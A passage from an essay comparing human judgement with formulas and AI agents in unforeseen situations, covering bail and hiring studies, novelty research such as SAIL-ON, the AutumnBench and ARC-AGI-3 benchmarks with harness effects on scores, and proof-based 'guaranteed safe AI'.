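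These results are a reason to doubt that human oversight will automatically correct a system's mistakes. But they are weak evidence about how well people handle unforeseen facts. In a written case, the doctor and the model have the same text, and its writer has already decided which facts to include, so the doctor has no chance to notice, for example, a rash that the text doesn't mention.

### When intuition deserves trust

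In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, who had spent his career studying errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who admired the intuitions of firefighters and nurses, tried to work out why they disagreed and found that they largely agreed. They concluded that intuition deserves trust when the environment has stable regularities and the person has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. They also concluded that a person's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it is sound.

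Neither the managers nor the judges had good feedback on their decisions. The managers in the hiring study generally didn't supervise the people they had hired. A bail judge can never find out what a detained defendant would have done if released, which may be why long experience didn't help.

Some experimental evidence supports the importance of feedback. Dressel and Farid found that untrained people predicted reoffending about as accurately as a commercial algorithm. Their participants learned after each answer whether it was right. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) got nearly the same result under similar conditions, but algorithms beat people in three other data sets. The gap was especially large when participants got no feedback, which is closer to the situation in real courts.

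Kahneman and Klein's conditions do not rule out trusting someone's intuition about an event missing from a model, because the event may still be familiar to that person, as allergies were to the cook. Her intuition deserves trust because she has relevant experience. It would deserve much less if the event were new to her too, since she could not have practised for it.

Knowing when to rely on a formula may be a skill. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (2020) studied forecasters who saw a model's predictions when people and the model performed about equally well. The people who were good at telling when the model would help were also good at forecasting. This fits the bail study, in which a minority of judges were good at overruling the algorithm, but it doesn't give the other judges an easy way to learn how.

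### Knowing, noticing and inventing

A person can have three advantages over a formula, and the cook had all three. She had information that the table lacked, noticed that it mattered, and thought of cooking rice.

Private information is the easiest of these to isolate, because researchers can give the formula the same facts and see whether the person's advantage disappears. Angelova and colleagues came close to this by building one algorithm that predicted each group's decisions from the facts in the official scoring system, and a second that also used details from the judges' reports, such as homelessness and the aggravating factors. The high-skill judges did about 1.5 percentage points better than the official algorithm, and their predictable use of all these facts explained almost none of that advantage.

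The researchers infer that the better judges had useful private information. This is a reasonable guess, but these judges generally decided before the hearing, from the written report alone, so they knew little that wasn't in it. Some of their advantage may have come from details that the researchers hadn't coded, and some from noticing that a familiar detail meant something different in a particular case. The data can't separate these explanations, because both show up only as a better result that the algorithm failed to predict.

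To isolate the ability to notice unforeseen facts, researchers would have to give a person and a formula the same complete record, including an odd fact that the formula could in principle use, and count how often each responded correctly. They would also need many ordinary cases with harmless oddities, so that people who treat every oddity as an exception score badly. Court and personnel records contain too few confirmed cases in which an odd fact justified overruling the formula, and they rarely include a person's reasons for overruling it.

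Invention is even harder to study with these data, because the researchers reduced each decision to hiring or not hiring, or to releasing or detaining. In the bail data, high-skill judges were 9.3 percentage points more likely to attach drug or alcohol conditions to a release and 12.8 points more likely to require supervision, while low-skill judges relied more on money bail. If treatment or supervision kept some defendants out of trouble, part of the better judges' success may come from changing defendants' behavior rather than predicting it, though Angelova and colleagues don't measure how much.

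Even these judges were choosing from a list of existing conditions. Nobody in the hiring or bail studies could get credit for thinking of a new option, because the researchers had fixed the possible acts before they compared the people with the formula.

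## How machines perform in situations they were not designed for

Researchers who study machines can create the unusual cases that are rare in court and hiring records. They let an agent master a game, change a rule without announcing it, and measure how soon the agent detects the change and how well it recovers.

A test of how agents handle change has to count false alarms, as a test of people would, and its measure of recovery depends on how long the test runs. Suppose one agent's win rate falls from 70% to 30% after a change and climbs steadily back to 70% over the next 100 games, while another's falls from 70% to 50% and stays there. After 100 games, each has lost about 20 games that it would otherwise have won, but only the second will keep losing more games than it did before the change.

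Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding success, assumes the world works the same way in training and afterwards. *NovGrid* (2022) describes a small grid world whose rules can change, along with several measures of how agents adapt.

### New dice in Monopoly

DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for much of this work through a programme called SAIL-ON. *NovPhy* (2023), which presents a set of physical puzzles, gives the programme's definition of novelty as a situation that violates an explicit or implicit assumption in an agent's model of the world. This covers more than unforeseen events. For example, a loaded die violates the assumption that a die is fair, even if the person making that assumption knows that dice can be loaded. A working group sorted novelties into eight levels, from new objects to new goals and events, and *Understanding and Estimating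 Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) reports that the programme's researchers later graded them as easy, medium or hard.

One SAIL-ON agent played Monopoly while the evaluators made changes they had hidden from its developers. According to *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021), the agent keeps a list of expected game values, such as the rent on each property and the chance of each dice roll, and uses them to evaluate positions. It reads some current values directly from the game and infers others from events, such as its sale of a property. When a value changes, the agent updates the list and evaluates positions using the new value.

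The rolls themselves reveal an extra die or an extra side. To detect a loaded die, the agent starts with a belief about each face, which works like a number of imaginary earlier rolls, and adds the real ones. If face i has come up n_i times in N real rolls and m_i times in M imaginary ones, its estimated probability is

$$\hat p_i = \frac{n_i + m_i}{N + M}$$

Suppose the agent starts with ten imaginary rolls of each face, and then sees 20 sixes in 60 real rolls. Its estimate for a six rises from 17% to 30/120, or 25%. If both dice are loaded in this way, the chance of moving exactly twelve squares rises from 2.8% to 6.25%, so a property twelve squares ahead of an opponent is worth more.

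This small formal model copes with some surprises, including a seventh side on a die, which is a new state in Karni and Vierø's sense. But the developers had to guess what kinds of thing might change, and only the details were hidden from them. Their list has no entry for a rule that lets two players merge their properties, just as the cook's table had no entry for guests.

### Leaving the design scope

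Wray, Jones and Laird (2025), in *Requirements for Recognition and Rapid Response to Unfamiliar Events*, call the assumptions that developers build into an agent its design scope. A self-driving car for North America, for example, might be trained only to drive on the right. They distinguish three ways of leaving the scope:

- The agent understands the situation but has never met that combination of values, like a car that has to go much faster than 100 mph.
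- The agent's sensors pick up what matters, but it has no concept for it, like a lane-following camera that has never been trained on snow.
- The agent can't perceive what matters at all, like a car near a volcano that can't tell lava from rock.

Most research concerns cases like the fast car. The cook's table failed more like the lane-following camera, because she heard the remark about the allergy but her table had no place to record it.

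Wray and colleagues find a fault in each of the options open to an agent in a situation it was not designed for. It can plan at length, but there may be no time. It can fall back on a default, as when a drone returns to base, but then it abandons its task and learns nothing. It can try to return to a more familiar situation, but this may not be possible. It can carry on as before and adapt slowly, but this is dangerous when a single mistake can destroy it. They cite a 2024 review of open-world learning by Kejriwal and others for this last danger. Some newer systems choose a response based on the type of novelty they identify, but the same type may require quick action in one situation and slow thought in another.

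Their own proposal borrows from psychological theories of emotion. The agent would constantly rate its situation on general scales, such as how novel and urgent it is, how well it suits the agent's goals, and how much control the agent has. These ratings, which psychologists call appraisals, would determine how the agent decides. A novel, urgent and unpleasant situation might call for a fast, safe reaction, while a novel but pleasant one might call for exploration.

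This is a sensible way to decide how long to think, but nobody has yet implemented it. It also leaves much of the relevance problem unsolved, because the cook can rate the allergy as urgent only after she has seen what it has to do with omelets. Wray and colleagues are generous in saying that people generally meet their requirements. For example, the bail judges who became harsher after an unrelated killing may have been acting on this kind of appraisal.

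### Learning an unfamiliar world by experiment

An agent can also write a new model of its environment. The agent WorldCoder (2024) uses a language model to write a Python program that models how a game works, and rewrites the program when its predictions fail. PoE-World (2025) combines many small programs that each describe one regularity. Both resemble Wong and colleagues' system, but they learn from what happens in a game rather than from a description of it.

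Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, compared people and language models at this kind of learning. They built 43 small grid worlds, called AutumnBench, to meet criteria that Ying and others proposed in 2025: the games should have a new structure, make intuitive sense to people, and vary in how they work and how players learn them. A player first explores a world for as long as they like, with no goal or score, and can reset it at any time. The player then takes one of three tests.

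| Test | Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | choose the hidden part of the last frame from six options | 44.2% | 16.7% |
| Change detection | say when one of the rules changed | 19.8% | not scored |
| Planning | bring part of the grid into a given arrangement | 55.8% | 39.9% |

The figure for random play in the planning test is based on a limit of 1,000 steps. Overall, OpenAI's o3, the best of the five models in the original comparison, scored 27.5%. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers added later, scored 39.9%, and people scored 90.2%.

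The gap between the model score of 39.9% and the human score of 90.2% must be larger than the gap between a model and a typical participant. For each problem, Warrier and colleagues took the 80th percentile of 20 people's scores. They had a fair reason for setting aside careless answers, since many online participants make little effort, but the method counts a prediction or planning problem as solved even if only five of the 20 people solved it. Each model had one attempt.

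The records of how people explored are more informative than the scores. Resets made up about an eighth of people's distinct actions, and waiting another eighth. For each of the original five models, the two together came to less than 7%. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, while the models did so far less. People's use of resets looks like a controlled experiment. Someone who wonders whether clicking on a square made a plant grow can reset the world, wait just as long without clicking, and see whether the plant grows anyway. Warrier and colleagues say they haven't shown that resetting causes better learning. The models also tended to keep the rules they had learned even when they recognised that the test contradicted those rules.

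They also tested a program that had the true rules of every world, and it still scored well below people on all three tests. Having the right model is evidently not enough, as with the agent in the Game of Life that knows the law of its world but can't work out the consequences. But this program was crude. It looked for plans by trying sequences of at most ten actions and for changed rules by acting at random, so a better planner with the same rules might well have beaten people.

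### Games without instructions

The best models now solve nearly all of François Chollet's original grid puzzles, so his organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation, has moved on to games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 of them, most of which the foundation keeps private. Each game is a series of levels on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to discover the rules and the aim. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The designers considered two games too similar if a program that solves both was less than half as long as two separate programs.

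Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of the ten completed every level. Games that failed this test went back to their developers. The claim that people solve 100% of the games therefore reflects how the games were chosen, and doesn't mean that a typical person solves them all.

Scores depend on how many actions a player needs. If a is the number the machine took to complete a level and h is the number a fairly typical successful person took, then

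$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap on the credit for unusually short solutions. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes five times as many scores 4% and has to stop. Later levels count for more, so the first of five is worth only a fifteenth of the game. On this scale, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

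When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A model would score about that much if it completed only the first level of one game in 13, as efficiently as a person. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored 39.9% on AutumnBench, where it could earn points by guessing and lost none for taking a long time to explore. Neither score alone measures how far the model was behind people.

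The scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model reached 30.16% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two figures for Astra from September, 62.7% and 99.9%.

### What a model remembers between moves

The two figures come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what information the model receives and retains. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own methods to preserve the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and to compress the record when it gets too long.

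OpenAI showed in July that a model's score can depend heavily on how the test harness handles its memory. In the official harness at the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every move and had to work out the game again from its notes. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters, which is room for at most 42 frames of 4,096 cells each. Keeping the reasoning and compressing the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize has since tested Astra both ways itself and found a similar effect.

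Memory mattered more than extended reasoning. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports, Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, well above its best result on the Standard harness. TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

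The Standard figure is better for comparing different companies' models, but the Provider Adapter figure seems fairer for comparing a machine with people, because the human testers could also remember their reasoning between moves. On the Provider Adapter harness, at maximum reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

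AutumnBench's models may have had a similar handicap. According to the paper's main text, they received their full history, but some of the prompts told them that they could see only the most recent states and should keep notes. The models are also much older than Astra, so the results are a poor guide to how far machines lag behind people now, if at all.

It is still unclear whether Astra had practised on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers can generate large numbers of imitation puzzles and train on them. It reports that Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's numbering of colours while solving an older puzzle, although it hadn't been told the numbering. The private games are deliberately unlike the public ones, which makes such practice less useful, but outsiders can't see what went into Astra's training.

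### Small models written by a large one

Astra is a very large learned model, but some of what it wrote while playing looks like a small formal model. On the Standard harness, its notes recorded objects, coordinates, rules and plans in an algebraic shorthand it invented for each game. One plan was to extend one mechanism to length 3, retract another to 2 and shorten the first to 1. In a separate set-up that let it run code, Astra wrote a program to navigate a maze, added programs for combat and moving guards as it encountered them, and wrote another to check its predictions against the screen.

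These notes and programs are close to the ad hoc models that Wong and colleagues proposed, but in this case nobody first showed the system finished programs for similar games. This is the best evidence so far that a machine can invent the parts of a small model as well as rearrange them.

Astra's results don't show that explicit models are necessary. Its highest scores came from the Provider Adapter, where its reasoning is hidden, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how far it relied on anything like a program. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists DreamTeam, a system in which six agents share a working program of the game and revise it as they play. Its developers reported 38.1% on the public games in May. Sol later scored 38.3% on the same games by keeping its reasoning, with no separate program. The comparison is rough because the underlying models may differ, but it gives no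 sign that writing out a model of the game as a program helped more than keeping the reasoning.

Help from people was less reliable. Researchers at Duke University wrote a harness with a few of the public games in mind. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The harness was itself designed for a limited range of situations, and most of the knowledge in it came from the people who wrote it.

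### What a puzzle game leaves out

*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* says that ARC Prize's games, like real-world tasks, require players to handle novelty and ambiguity, to plan and to adapt. The organisation's report on Astra is more modest, saying that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world, and that Astra's success does not make it a general intelligence.

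In several respects, these games are more accurately described as small worlds with hidden rules. A player doesn't know the rules, but does know that they exist, that there is a solution, and that everything relevant is on the screen. The player also has a list of possible actions and can restart the level after a mistake, whereas the cook can't take back an omelet once her guest has eaten it.

These games are still a serious test of one ability that critics thought machines lacked. Felin and Holweg said that existing systems relied on memorised answers. Such answers would be of little use in a private game with new rules. Astra also had to work out its goal, which is a step towards formulating the problem for itself.

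The cook, by contrast, thought she already knew what the problem was and had to notice that it had changed. Change detection in AutumnBench comes closer to this, and it was Claude Opus 4.6's weakest test. Even there, the player knew from the instructions that a rule would change and could look out for it. A closer test would give no warning of changes and would include one fact that mattered among weeks of routine work. SAIL-ON partly did this by hiding its changes, but it used a game, and its agents knew that they were in a competition about novelty.

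### Proofs about a model of the world

Some safety researchers want AI systems to act only within a model that people can inspect. David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others set out this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification according to the model.

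A proof that a machine is safe would be far better than a developer's assurance, because other people could check it. But the proof is only as reliable as the model it is based on. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of a disaster is at most one in a million if the model is right, and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. The overall chance of a disaster could then be as high as about 1%, ten thousand times the figure in the proof. A stricter proof would barely lower that overall risk.

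The model could specify only limits, such as the highest temperature an oven can reach, and leave the rest open, as Kosoy and Appel's partial hypotheses do. That makes it less likely to be false, but it can still omit a kind of harm, which will then be missing from the specification too.

A designer can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simple backup when they fail. This works well when stopping is safe and the system measures something that reveals the danger. An oven, for example, can shut itself off when it gets hotter than predicted, whatever the cause. An aircraft can't simply stop, so it needs a different backup, and Wray and colleagues say that for any fallback, someone has to decide beforehand what will trigger it and what it will do. A kitchen robot with a proof about eggs would get no warning when an allergic guest sat down, because every egg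 would still behave as the model predicted.
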